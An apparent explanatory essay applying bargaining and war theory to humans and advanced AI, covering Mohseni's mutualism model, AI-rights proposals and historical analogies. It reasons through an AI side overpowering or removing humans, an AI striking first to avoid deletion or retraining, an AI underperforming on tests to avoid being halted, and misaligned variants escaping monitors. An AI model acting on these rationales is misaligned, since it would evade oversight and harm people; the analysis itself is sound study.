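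| | Chance falls from 5% to 1% | Chance falls from 70% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value to humans of fighting now | 0.06 | 1.36 |
| Value to the AI side of fighting now | 1.82 | 0.52 |
| Most that humans could expect from peace | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| The same, if the AI side makes the final offer | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Result | Peace and a small early payment | War |

The war wastes 0.12. Both sides would do better if the AI side gave humans 0.70 in each period, for totals of 1.40 to humans and 0.60 to the AI side. But in the second period the AI side would have to hand over 70% of the stake when it could take almost all of it. Humans can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them in the first period.

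Neither side in this example is uncertain about anything, unlike in wars that start because one side misjudges the other. Powell thought the run-up to the Second World War needed both explanations. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and kept making concessions. As it learned more, it became less willing to settle. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

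### How far and how fast

In the second example, war required a human chance of winning above 58%, but that threshold depends on how much of the future is at stake. If the stake renewed itself for ten periods instead of two, and the human chance fell to 5% after the first, a starting chance of 16% would be enough to cause a war, because one period's stake would be small compared with what humans would be giving up.

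That calculation keeps the damage from war fixed while the future gets longer, so the damage looks small relative to the stake. Powell's own model has no final period, and fighting permanently destroys a fixed fraction *f* of the stake. If both sides are very patient, war is certain once the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). If war destroys 12% of the stake, the jump has to exceed about 14 percentage points, and if it destroys 20%, the jump has to exceed 25. If war destroys half the stake, no jump is large enough. Powell therefore doubted Fearon's finding that, for patient states, even a small jump in power at a river or mountain pass could start a war. A jump below the threshold can still lead to war if the rising side would keep all the later gains from peace for itself.

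Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose the human chance of winning falls from 70% to 5% by 5 points a year, a war would destroy 12% of everything, and both sides value next year's gains at 99% of this year's. No single year's fall comes near the 14 points that would cause war by itself. But fighting at once is worth about 62% of the whole future to humans, while the most the AI side could give them in peace is the entire stake for 13 years and about a sixth of it after that, which is worth only 27%.

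If humans start with a 5% chance of winning instead, fighting is worth about 4% of the whole future to them, or as much as having the entire stake for a little more than four years. If that chance fell to zero over fifty years, the AI side could keep the peace by giving them about a tenth of the stake each year until then and nothing afterward. Humans would get more than their odds seem to justify during the decline, because those early shares would have to make up for the later years when they got nothing. A generous early settlement therefore doesn't show that the terms will last.

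These models predict quiet erosion when a side declines slowly from weakness, and preventive conflict when it declines quickly from strength. Goldstein expects AI strength to grow quickly, for three reasons. AI systems get predictably better with more data and computing power. They sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once, as researchers found in 2022 when larger language models suddenly improved on certain tests. And AI that helps build better AI could speed up its own progress. The sudden improvements are the weakest reason, since a leap on one test doesn't imply a similar leap in the odds of winning a war, which depend on many abilities and on how many machines an AI side controls.

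Humans start from a strong position, because no AI system today could win a war against them. If their odds of winning then fell within a few years, Powell's model would predict that humans act early. They might not have to fight, since in Mohseni's two-period version they can halt the transition to more independent AI. But they would have to notice the decline in time, which may be difficult if AI capabilities are as hard to measure as Goldstein fears. If they realised only when their odds had reached 5%, they would be bargaining from a weak position.

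### Why an early promise has no force of its own

In Fearon's and Powell's models, a side decides in each round by comparing what it would get by accepting with what it would get by fighting. Both depend only on the odds, the costs and what it expects to happen next, not on what the sides have said to each other. The AI side might therefore mean its promise in the first period and still have no reason to keep it in the second. A promise affects the outcome only if breaking it would change one of these factors, for example because someone would punish the AI side or because it could not physically take back what it had given away.

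A fall in leverage doesn't reopen the terms at once. Suppose the shopkeeper and the developer have settled, with a third of the strip going to the shopkeeper. The developer then finishes a second road to his site, so the locked gate no longer hinders him. Going to court would now be worth 65% of the strip to him, but he already has 67%, so he leaves the parking lines alone. A year later, his brother-in-law qualifies as a lawyer and offers to represent him for free. Going to court is now worth 80% of the strip to the developer, so he reopens the dispute.

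What happens between those two points depends on whether the stronger side can change things without the other's consent. Fearon suspected, but did not prove, that a division neither side would fight over stays as it is when both must agree to any change. The developer doesn't need the brother-in-law's agreement if he can move his fence a few centimetres each month and no single move is worth a lawsuit.

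A settlement can also fail because keeping the peace is expensive. Powell describes a state that could deter its enemy for ever but would have to pay for the weapons every year, and might prefer one war that ended the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If humans kept their share because they could sabotage power stations, the AI side would have to guard them every year, and might decide that removing the saboteurs once would be cheaper.

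Humans might also fail to act as one party. In another of Powell's models, a governing faction chooses a war that is bad for the country because winning would help it stay in power. The faction prefers a larger part of a smaller total. A human government that expected to lose office if it accepted a declining share might also choose war. A government that would be safely out of office before the decline began might accept almost any terms.

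### A smaller share of a larger stake

Humans can get richer even as their share falls. If their share halves while the stake triples, they end up with 50% more than they had. The table uses an invented example in which the stake grows a thousandfold and human leverage fades. It shows the largest share the AI side would concede at each stage, which is the human chance of winning plus the AI side's cost of conflict.

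| Stake | Human chance of winning | Cost to the AI side of removing humans | Most it would concede | The same in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 8 units | 13% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 8 units | 2.8% | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 8 units | 0.18% | 18 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 2 units | 0.002% | 2 |

Humans' share falls at every stage, but the amount they receive more than doubles before it starts to fall. Someone looking only at human living standards in the second row would conclude that the settlement was working well. The amount later drops because humans lose the last few points of odds.

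Mohseni argues that growth gives an AI side that doesn't care about humans no reason to satisfy them, even though doing so would take very little of a rich AI side's resources. If the AI side cares about people even slightly, however, it does matter that so little is needed, and growth makes generosity easier.

The human share of things in fixed supply matters however large the economy becomes. Earth's land area is fixed, for example, so a smaller share of it means less land. A family whose income doubles while the rent on its farm rises fivefold may be richer in most ways and still have to leave it.

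The prediction of war also depends on how people value wealth. The two-period example assumes that each extra unit is worth as much to humans as the last. Suppose instead that they mainly want enough to live well, which takes half a unit per period, and that the stake grows from 1 unit in the first period to 100 in the second. If the human chance of winning falls from 70% to 5%, they can still count on about 5 units in the second period, so it would be foolish to start a war with a 30% chance of losing everything. If their chance falls to zero instead, the AI side would concede at most 0.08 units, far less than they need, so they have good reason to fight while their chance is still 70%.

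## A formal model of humans and AI with unequal power

In a preprint of November 2026, Aydin Mohseni, an assistant professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, built a model around comparing a settlement between humans and AI with the world before AI. Fearon and Powell had no reason to make this kind of comparison, because they were studying states that had always had rivals. Mohseni borrows the word *mutualism* from biology for a relationship in which humans do better than they did before AI and the AI does better than it would alone. He then works out how long a mutualism can last as AI grows more capable.

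Other researchers have had little time to check the paper, though Mohseni has published his code. He says he used the AI model Claude to help with the mathematics and the drafting, and that he reviewed the proofs himself.

### The parts of the model

In the model, humans hold a share of all resources and the AI holds the rest. A more capable AI produces more of whatever it aims at from the same resources. An AI with a capability of 100 and 70% of the resources produces 70 units if humans cooperate. They can cooperate only if they hold some minimum share, which Mohseni sets at 5% in most of his examples. Without their cooperation, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that output, so θ measures its independence from humans and 1 − θ measures its dependence on them.

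Humans get welfare from their share of resources, and each extra unit adds less than the last. Technology can raise the welfare they get from a given amount. In Mohseni's standard formula, humans need one third of the resources to match the pre-AI baseline if resources become three times as productive in human hands, and one tenth if they become ten times as productive. This needed share is denoted *n*.

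If the two sides fail to agree, humans lose some fraction of their pre-AI welfare, which is their cost of conflict. At 0.5, they keep half of that welfare. The AI carries on alone. Humans have no chance of winning, unlike the weaker states in Fearon's model, but they can do damage equal to a fraction γ of the AI's full capability.

Mohseni splits the gains by Nash's bargaining rule, with a weight for each side's bargaining power. The AI's weight can be anything from 0 to 1, and the humans' weight is 1 minus the AI's.

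### When a good deal is possible

Start with an AI that has no concern for humans at all. It will cooperate only if that leaves it with more output than going it alone. With full cooperation it produces its capability times its own share of the resources, and alone it produces θ times its capability, minus the damage humans do. So the largest share it would concede is its dependence plus the damage, or (1 − θ) + γ. Humans can end up better off than before AI only if

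(1 − θ) + γ > *n*.

Suppose the AI has a capability of 100, depends on humans for 20% of its output and would lose another 5% to damage in a conflict. Without humans, it would produce 80 units, or 75 after the damage. It would also produce 75 if it cooperated and humans held a quarter of the resources, so it will not accept a deal that gives them more than 25%. If humans need a third to be as well off as before AI, no deal the AI would accept can give them that much. They might still agree to 20%, say, if conflict would be worse, but they would be poorer than before.

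If better technology cuts the resources humans need to one tenth, any share between 10% and 25% leaves humans better off than before AI and the AI better off than in a conflict. Humans benefit because they need less, even though they have gained no leverage.

Capability affects the calculation only through γ. An AI with ten times the capability and the same independence would produce 800 units alone and 1,000 with cooperation, so its dependence would still be 0.20. But if humans could still destroy only 5 units, γ would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

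He doesn't count a relationship that rests on damage alone as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no humans. After establishing the main condition, he sets γ to zero for the rest of the paper, so his later results leave out the human ability to do harm.

### Why a possible deal may not happen

The condition shows what the AI would concede if pressed, but an AI that bargains strongly would concede less. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to the settings he uses to illustrate this, in which humans need 33%, lose half their pre-AI welfare if talks fail, and can do no damage. Humans would refuse anything below about 13%, because conflict would be no worse for them.

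| AI's independence | Most the AI would concede | Human share if the AI's bargaining power is 0.15 | Human share if it is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 19% | 14% |

In the first row, the AI would lose four fifths of its output without humans, but if it bargains strongly, humans get only 22%, less than the 33% they need. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the human share falls to 13%, even if the AI could produce nothing on its own. An AI with very strong bargaining power gives humans just enough to keep them contributing, or just enough that they don't prefer conflict, whichever is more.

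Mohseni proves that the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power or when humans would lose more from conflict. This result assumes that the two sides reach an agreement. Above an independence of about 0.87 in the table's example, the most the AI would concede is less than the least humans would accept, so the two sides reach no agreement and humans get their fallback.

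### Competition helps whoever is scarce

Competition among AIs would weaken an AI's strong bargaining position. If several AIs bid to work with humans, each raises its offer until winning is no better than losing, and humans receive the full value of their cooperation. In the first row of the table, that would lift them from 22% to 80%. In the last row, it would lift them only from 14% to 20%, which is still too little. Competition doesn't make human cooperation more valuable to an AI that can produce the same things itself.

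Humans can also compete with each other. Suppose the AI needs chips that either of two identical countries could make. If one asks for a good price, the other can win the contract by asking for slightly less, and they keep undercutting each other until both offer to work for no more than their fallback. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the chips. A group keeps leverage only if the AI can't replace it, for example because it is the only supplier or because all the suppliers bargain together.

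He also works through a case in which 5% of people control the computing supply chain. They stay above their baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if it gives no weight to their welfare. To stay above theirs, the other 95% need the AI to give their welfare a weight of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. This gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict. If he gives the majority the same values for both as the 5%, it needs no such weight at that level of independence.

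Some economists would object that, by the principle of comparative advantage, even a far more capable AI gains from leaving some work to people, just as a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist. Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that human jobs have a future. Mohseni accepts it but says it shows only that people add something. Their contribution must also be worth more than the share they need.

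*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, explains why the added value could become tiny. In his model, AI can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. If people did some of the tasks that growth depends on, their output would stay the same size while AI's kept expanding, and this would hold back growth. The economy therefore ends up using AI for every task that growth requires.

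People can still work alongside AI, or keep jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as some crafts and hospitality. Their pay can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing everyone took 1% of the economy's computing capacity, losing everyone's work would reduce output by about 1%. As computing capacity grows, that percentage falls towards zero, and so does the largest share of output that an AI indifferent to humans would give up to keep them working.

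### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from humans and can't be hurt by them, only alignment can keep humans above the baseline. In Mohseni's model, the AI puts a weight between 0 and 1 on human welfare and the rest on its own output.

Suppose the AI is fully independent, has all the bargaining power and has a capability of 100, and humans need one tenth of the resources. His formula then requires a weight of about 0.96. At a capability of 10,000, it requires 0.9996. A more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to humans, so it has to care more about them to leave them the same share.

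These figures depend on Mohseni's units for human welfare and AI output, and he attaches no meaning to those units. A weight of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that an AI would have to be 96% benevolent in any ordinary sense. It matters more whether the required weight keeps rising towards 1 as the AI grows more capable. The weight stays constant if resources become more productive in human hands at the same rate. It is about 0.73 when productivity and capability are both 100, and also when both are 10,000.

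### A path from dependence to independence

To show how the parts of the model combine, Mohseni traces one imagined route from an AI that depends on people (position 0) to one that doesn't (position 1). Along the way, the AI's capability grows a thousandfold, its independence rises from 0.1 to 1, its bargaining power from 0.15 to 1, and the human cost of conflict from 0.2 to 0.95. The share humans need stays at one third.

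If the AI doesn't care about humans, they fall below their pre-AI baseline at 0.27. At that point the AI still depends on humans for almost two thirds of its output. A deal that would keep humans above the baseline remains possible until 0.63, but they lack the bargaining power to get it.

The path is an illustration, and its positions don't correspond to dates. The gap between 0.27 and 0.63 comes largely from assuming that the AI's bargaining power rises fastest at the beginning. Mohseni reports the first row of the next table, and the other rows apply his formulas with one setting changed.

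| Setting | Humans fall below the baseline at | No acceptable deal could prevent it after |
|---|---|---|
| Mohseni's path | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| AI's bargaining power rises at a steady rate | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| AI's bargaining power stays at 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Humans can always destroy 10% of the AI's full output | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Resources become ten times as productive in human hands along the way | 0.52 | 0.94 |

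Here, the ability to do damage only slightly delays the point at which humans fall below the baseline, because a strong bargainer gives them little of what it would be willing to concede. Better human technology delays it much longer. Mohseni's path leaves human technology unchanged while AI becomes a thousand times as capable, which seems too pessimistic if humans can use any of the AI's inventions. But humans fall below the baseline before the end in every row, because the AI ends up fully independent.

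### Thousands of combinations

A single path can be misleading, so Mohseni also ran the model at 16,384 combinations of seven settings, spread evenly over ranges that he chose. Capability ranged from 1 to 10,000, for example, and independence from 0 to 1. The main condition held at 62.3% of the combinations, but humans ended up above their baseline with an uncaring AI at only 36.8%. At the other 25.5%, where the condition also held, a good deal existed but the AI's bargaining power kept humans from getting it.

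These fractions are not probabilities, because they depend on how the combinations were chosen. Independence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the AI needs humans for more than half of its output in about half of the combinations. The combinations with high independence are more relevant for someone who expects advanced AI to be nearly independent. Without alignment, humans did well in 4.1% of the 294 combinations in which independence, AI bargaining power and the harm to humans from conflict were all high, compared with 99.6% of the 786 in which all three were low.

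The main pattern doesn't depend much on using Nash's rule. In a test of 512 combinations, humans stayed above the baseline without alignment in 36% of them under Nash's rule and 39% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A rule that equalises the two sides' absolute gains raised this to 59%, but Mohseni discounts that figure because it requires comparing human welfare with AI output in units he chose arbitrarily.

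### Halting

In a two-period version of the model, humans can also stop the transition to more capable, independent AI after the first period, which preserves that period's terms. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again under the new balance of power. Humans stop the transition when they expect the second deal to be worse than the first. This is Powell's commitment problem, except that it leads to a halt instead of a war.

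In Mohseni's example, the AI starts with a capability of 2 and depends heavily on humans. If it doesn't care about them, his formulas give humans 62% of the resources in the first period and leave the AI with less than one unit of output. In the second period, the AI's capability is 100 and humans have better technology, so 19% of the resources would give them the same welfare as 62% did before. The AI could hand over 19% and still produce 81 units, but if its independence has reached 0.9, it won't concede more than 10%. Humans foresee this and halt, and both sides lose a future that could have been far better.

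Mohseni tried 1,681 combinations of independence and bargaining power for the second period. Humans halted wastefully in 65% of them when the AI had no alignment and in 86% when its alignment weight was 0.8. At that weight, the AI gives humans everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts fell to 43% of combinations at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. A partly aligned AI can make people more reluctant to continue than an indifferent one. If the AI could commit to a second-period share, wasteful halts would disappear at every level of alignment.

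Humans also need to know what kind of AI they face. Mohseni considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Such an AI gains by doing badly on tests, as long as it loses less by hiding its ability than it expects to gain by being allowed to continue. An aligned AI does the same if it values continuing. People then couldn't tell from a deliberate failure whether the AI is on their side, and the tests would miss most of the AIs they were meant to catch. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because people would stop trusting low scores if such AIs were common.

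In the model, a halt works perfectly. Humans decide together, the first deal stays in force, and the AI doesn't grow stronger in the meantime. If one country kept building, or the AI improved without anyone noticing, the balance of power would no longer support the old terms, just as if there had been no halt.

### One AI or many

Mohseni mostly treats AI as a single party, although developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. He considers what happens if variants that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned variant that leaves humans 10% keeps 90%, so a misaligned variant that leaves them nothing will outgrow it unless someone catches and punishes the misaligned one. If monitors detect half of the misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one they detect, the average penalty is 25%. That is more than the 10% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants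 die out. If monitors detect only one in ten, the average penalty is 5% and the misaligned variants take over.

Monitoring works less well if the monitors are AIs from the same population. With an initial detection rate of one half, misaligned variants still die out when they are rare, but they take over once they make up more than 60% of the population, because too few honest monitors remain.

Mohseni also reran the path with a mixed population of AIs, 80% of which had an alignment weight of 0.99 or more. Average human welfare stayed above the baseline until 0.75 if the mix of variants never changed. With fast selection, it fell below the baseline at 0.29. Selection among AIs might not work this way, since developers choose which systems to copy and might favour the ones that treat people well. Mohseni counts such choices as a kind of penalty on the other systems.

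In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. Thompson assumes an AI that does not care about humans and is too strong for any government to punish. If there are several such AIs and people can move between them, each has a reason to take less, because the people it robs will leave and produce for a rival.

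If there is only one AI, its patience protects people. Suppose it could either seize 100 units this year and get only 10 a year afterward, because people would have little reason to work, or take 40 a year indefinitely. In Thompson's formula, it prefers the steady 40 if it values next year's gains at more than two thirds of this year's. He expects a digital mind without a natural lifespan to be at least that patient. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might pay them in advance for goods they haven't made yet, because it couldn't seize those goods.

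The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Thompson asks whether the AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether humans would be as well off as before. A patient AI that takes only as much as it can without making people stop working is very close to Mohseni's strong bargainer. The protections Thompson describes also depend on the AI wanting what people will produce. People can refuse to mine zinc, his main example, but an AI with its own mining robots wouldn't need them to dig up the ore. It wouldn't need people's work to use land or sunlight either.

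Thompson grants that a self-sufficient AI might still do harm as a side effect, such as through pollution, and suggests that humans could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what humans would pay with if the AI had no use for anything they could supply.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The claim that alignment has to become nearly perfect assumes that the AI has *insatiable* goals, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources, relative to what humans get from them, keeps growing with its capability. Mohseni acknowledges that this could be false. He reran all 16,384 combinations with goals for which that value doesn't grow with capability, and the share requiring an alignment weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 fell from 41.9% to zero. The share that goes well without alignment stayed at 36.8%, because capability has no effect on those cases.

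Even in the second set, the AI gains something from every extra unit of resources. An AI that needed 60% of the resources for its goal and had no use for more would lose nothing by leaving humans 40%, so the bargaining problem would largely disappear. Mohseni replies that humans may want the power to correct an AI as well as enough to live on, and that having this power requires some alignment even from an easily satisfied AI.

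### What humans fall back on

Mohseni warns that an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials. This matters as much as any of the trends, because the AI's independence couldn't push humans below their old standard of living unless they also suffered a loss of this kind.

Restrepo's model gives a reason for doubt, because in it total wages end up at least as high as before AI, even though labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing. If wages fell, a group of workers could set up a zone without advanced AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. But the owners of the land and energy would then earn more, and Restrepo calculates that wages and rents together would still rise.

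When the AI side outbids a tenant farmer for a field, the farmer loses and the field's owner gains. As long as humans own most of the world's land and energy, and the AI side pays for what it uses, the losses fall on people who own little, and humans as a group could compensate them. Mohseni's argument is much stronger if the AI side has bought most of these resources or can take them without paying.

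*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future between these two. If AI respects human ownership of physical capital, a human economy could continue beside the AI economy while shrinking towards zero as a share of the total. Humans might then keep what they had but miss almost all of the growth, which would leave them at Mohseni's baseline. That outcome depends on AI continuing to honour property claims even when it could profit by ignoring them.

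## Theory: what could make an early settlement last

AIs might go on honouring human property long after they could take it, because they need property rules to trade with one another. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thought most of the experts at a workshop he had just attended were missing the big picture when they stressed the importance of future robots having the right values. He compared humans to someone choosing a country to retire to, who looks for low prices, people he likes and protection from thieves, and cares much less about what the locals believe. Once robots far outstrip people, humans will likewise have few skills to sell and some property to live on. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, Hanson expected the income from that property to buy humans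 a comfortable, though not central, place in a vastly richer world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on the same blog, he added that interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could support many descendants if property stays secure.

### Law that AIs need for themselves

Barnett gives two reasons why AIs would comply. First, they would inherit human legal customs, and confiscating old people's savings is unpopular even though the old could not physically prevent it. Second, each generation of AIs would eventually become obsolete, so an AI that helped dispossess outdated owners would set a precedent for its own treatment.

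Most human leverage is worth less as the AI side gets richer, but the protection that comes from AIs' need to trust one another's property claims gets stronger relative to what it protects. Suppose human property yields 2% of everything the economy produces. AIs would lose by seizing it if doing so made them trust one another's claims less and spend an extra 3% of output on guards and lawsuits. If growth then shrank the human part to 0.1%, the gain from seizing it would shrink too, while the cost of distrust would grow with the economy and stay near 3% of output.

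Whoever seized the human share would keep it, while the resulting loss would fall on everyone. If one of a thousand equal AIs seizes the human 0.1%, it loses only a thousandth of the 3%, or 0.003%. To deter it, the other 999 would have to punish it. Wei Dai's point about classes that consume much and produce little applies here. The other AIs would lose nothing they need if humans were robbed, so they would step in only because of the precedent.

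AIs could also save the precedent by narrowing it to protect only their own property. They could then take everything humans own and still trust one another. People have drawn lines like this easily enough. European settlers enforced strict property law among themselves while they took land from the people already living on it. Hanson's own post contains a small example, in which his law students said he should lose all human privileges if he chose to become a robot.

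Hanson requires that one law cover everyone, but he gives AIs no particular reason to meet this condition. Barnett's point about obsolescence gives them one, but only if they cannot easily separate a rule against robbing old AIs from a rule against robbing anyone. It looks very easy for AIs to write a rule that leaves humans out. This would be harder if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and owed each other money, because confiscating what humans own would then hurt AI creditors and partners. An AI that could hand its wealth to a successor with the same goals would not need a rule protecting the old.

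The argument also holds only if there are many AIs, because a single dominant AI would have no trading partners to reassure. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that fair markets have appeared only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, but thought AIs might play fair if many of them competed with each other.

Even a law that everyone obeys can change. Hanson noted that citizens of a democracy that admits many immigrants might worry that the newcomers will vote to overturn the law under which the citizens prosper. AIs with a say in making the law could lawfully tax idle land or let human claims lapse after fifty years.

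### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs legal rights, and bases its case on the value of trade rather than on fear of a precedent. It starts from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that built it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. If a system's goals overlap 40% with the company's, the company will gladly replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. An AI that can plan ahead expects this and has a reason to strike first. Threatening it with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

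They model the situation as a simple game. Each side can either attack, meaning it tries to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | AI side attacks | AI side leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI side 0 |
| Humans leave the AI side alone | Humans 0, AI side 5,000 | 3,000 each |

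Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left in which to sue. A right for AIs not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Suppose that under such a right, humans who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yields a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves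 humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Such a right is also a pure transfer, so the more it gives AIs, the more humans gain by withdrawing it. Any promise by AIs to make yearly payments to humans has the same flaw, with the roles reversed.

Ordinary contracts are different because both parties gain from each one. An AI could design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. In their example, each side gains 3 from every exchange, and the exchanges can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner.

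That calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this holds only if the sides are very patient. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 and never catches up with the attack. To pass 5,000, a side must value each round at more than 99.94% of the one before. With one exchange a day, this means valuing next year's gains at more than 80% of this year's. An AI might well be that patient, but the example shows that the gains from trade must be large compared with the prize for attacking.

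Even with trade, mutual attack remains stable if each side expects it of the other, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The more the trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If all future trade is worth 5,100 to a side, it should trade only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will too. If the trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can promote peace between groups of humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in most of these cases, both sides continued to have something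 to sell.

The gains from trade between humans and AIs may not last. An AI side with a patience of 0.9999 that gains 3 a round values endless trade at 30,000. If machines come to do most of what people were selling and the gain falls to 0.3 a round, the trade is worth 3,000, which is less than the AI side would get by attacking. Peace can also break down long before the trade runs out. If both sides know which exchange will be the last, each has a reason to attack then, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace depends on there being no fixed final round.

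Salib and Goldstein also accept that their proposal fails once humans have nothing to offer. Even if human work were worthless, AIs would have a reason for peace while they could still buy land, energy and other resources from people. But once humans had sold those resources, perhaps at a good price, they would have no leverage left. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage, and they set aside AIs strong enough to reliably overpower humanity.

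As an example of peace between unequal partners, they mention the small cleaner fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth. Mohseni examines similar cases from biology and finds that the weaker partner usually survives because the stronger one still needs it. The mitochondria in our cells, which descend from bacteria, still supply most of the cells' energy. But *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the job it still needed them for. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni adds that a weaker partner can also survive because the stronger one controls its breeding, as people do with farm animals, but supporters of trade don't want that future for humans.

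### Why elites gave away votes

Some weak parties have won terms that lasted after their threat had passed, and the spread of voting rights is a leading example. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain why the ruling elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, such as during a slump. The elite can buy them off in those years, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes.

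Suppose the economy produces 1 each year, and a revolution would destroy so much that the poor would get only 0.3 a year from then on. At a patience of 0.9, revolution is worth 3 to them. If they can threaten to revolt one year in ten, and the elite hands over all output in each of those years, the poor expect 1 now and 0.9 later, a total of 1.9, so they do better by revolting. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because a voting majority can set taxes in quiet years too. A third of output every year would be worth 3.3 to the poor, more than they would get from revolution.

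Now suppose the poor can threaten revolution one year in three. Handouts in the dangerous years would be worth up to 4, so the elite can keep power by handing over three quarters of output whenever the danger returns. The poor therefore need lasting power when their threat is fleeting, because only a frequent threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might help explain why Germany, with a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

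Humans bargaining with an AI side would be like poor people who get only one chance to revolt. The handouts would then be worth at most 1 to them, compared with 3 for revolting. On this reasoning, humans should use their early leverage to get a lasting say in decisions rather than a stream of payments.

A vote lasts better than a promise because the rich don't have to decide every year to honour it. Voters can also defend it by electing the governments that control the police, the courts and the army. The 2000 model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, but real elites have sometimes done so. Black men in the American South won the vote after the Civil War, but after the federal government stopped protecting them, state governments had taken it from most of them by the early twentieth century. European workers kept the vote while factories and mass armies needed more and more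 of them, so their leverage apart from the vote was growing. It is hard to tell how much of the vote's durability came from the institution and how much from the workers' strength.

An equivalent for humans would be the power to decide something that matters to AIs. Humans might have to approve each new generation of AI before anyone trains it, or hold a majority on the body that allocates electricity. In Europe in 1900, the soldiers and policemen who upheld elections mostly came from the families that had gained the vote, which helped to protect it. If AIs run the power grid and the police, a human vote would lack that protection, because it would count only if AIs carried out the result.

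Letting AIs vote would also be a problem because one AI could make a million copies of itself, each with a vote. Salib and Goldstein think human safety probably doesn't require giving AIs political rights, so under their scheme humans could trade with AIs without letting them vote. But it is unclear whether AIs that owned most of the economy would accept being governed by people who owned little of it.

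### Guarantees

In the parking dispute, the developer could reassure the shopkeeper about the future by paying him cash today, leaving the title deed with a solicitor or agreeing to a heavy fine if he ever moved the fence. These measures work well because the developer cannot overpower the court that enforces them. An AI side that had become much stronger than humans could probably overpower any court that humans ran.

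*Payment up front* does not depend on a court once the payment has arrived. It would address the problem in the two-period example, where the human chance of winning falls from 70% to 5% and humans fight because fighting is worth 1.36 to them and peace at most 1.13. If humans could have the whole of the first period's stake and secure 0.4 of the second's in advance, peace would be worth 1.4 to them. The AI side would keep 0.6, more than the 0.52 it could expect from a war.

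But a stronger AI side could take back land, money or power stations. An up-front payment is safe from a party of any strength only if humans have already used it, nobody can take it back or the AI side doesn't want it. A cure for a disease meets all three conditions, as does knowledge of how to grow more food on less land. Such knowledge also reduces the share of resources that humans need to match the pre-AI baseline, though it can't replace the land itself. In Mohseni's condition for a good deal, needing one point less counts as much as being able to do one point more damage.

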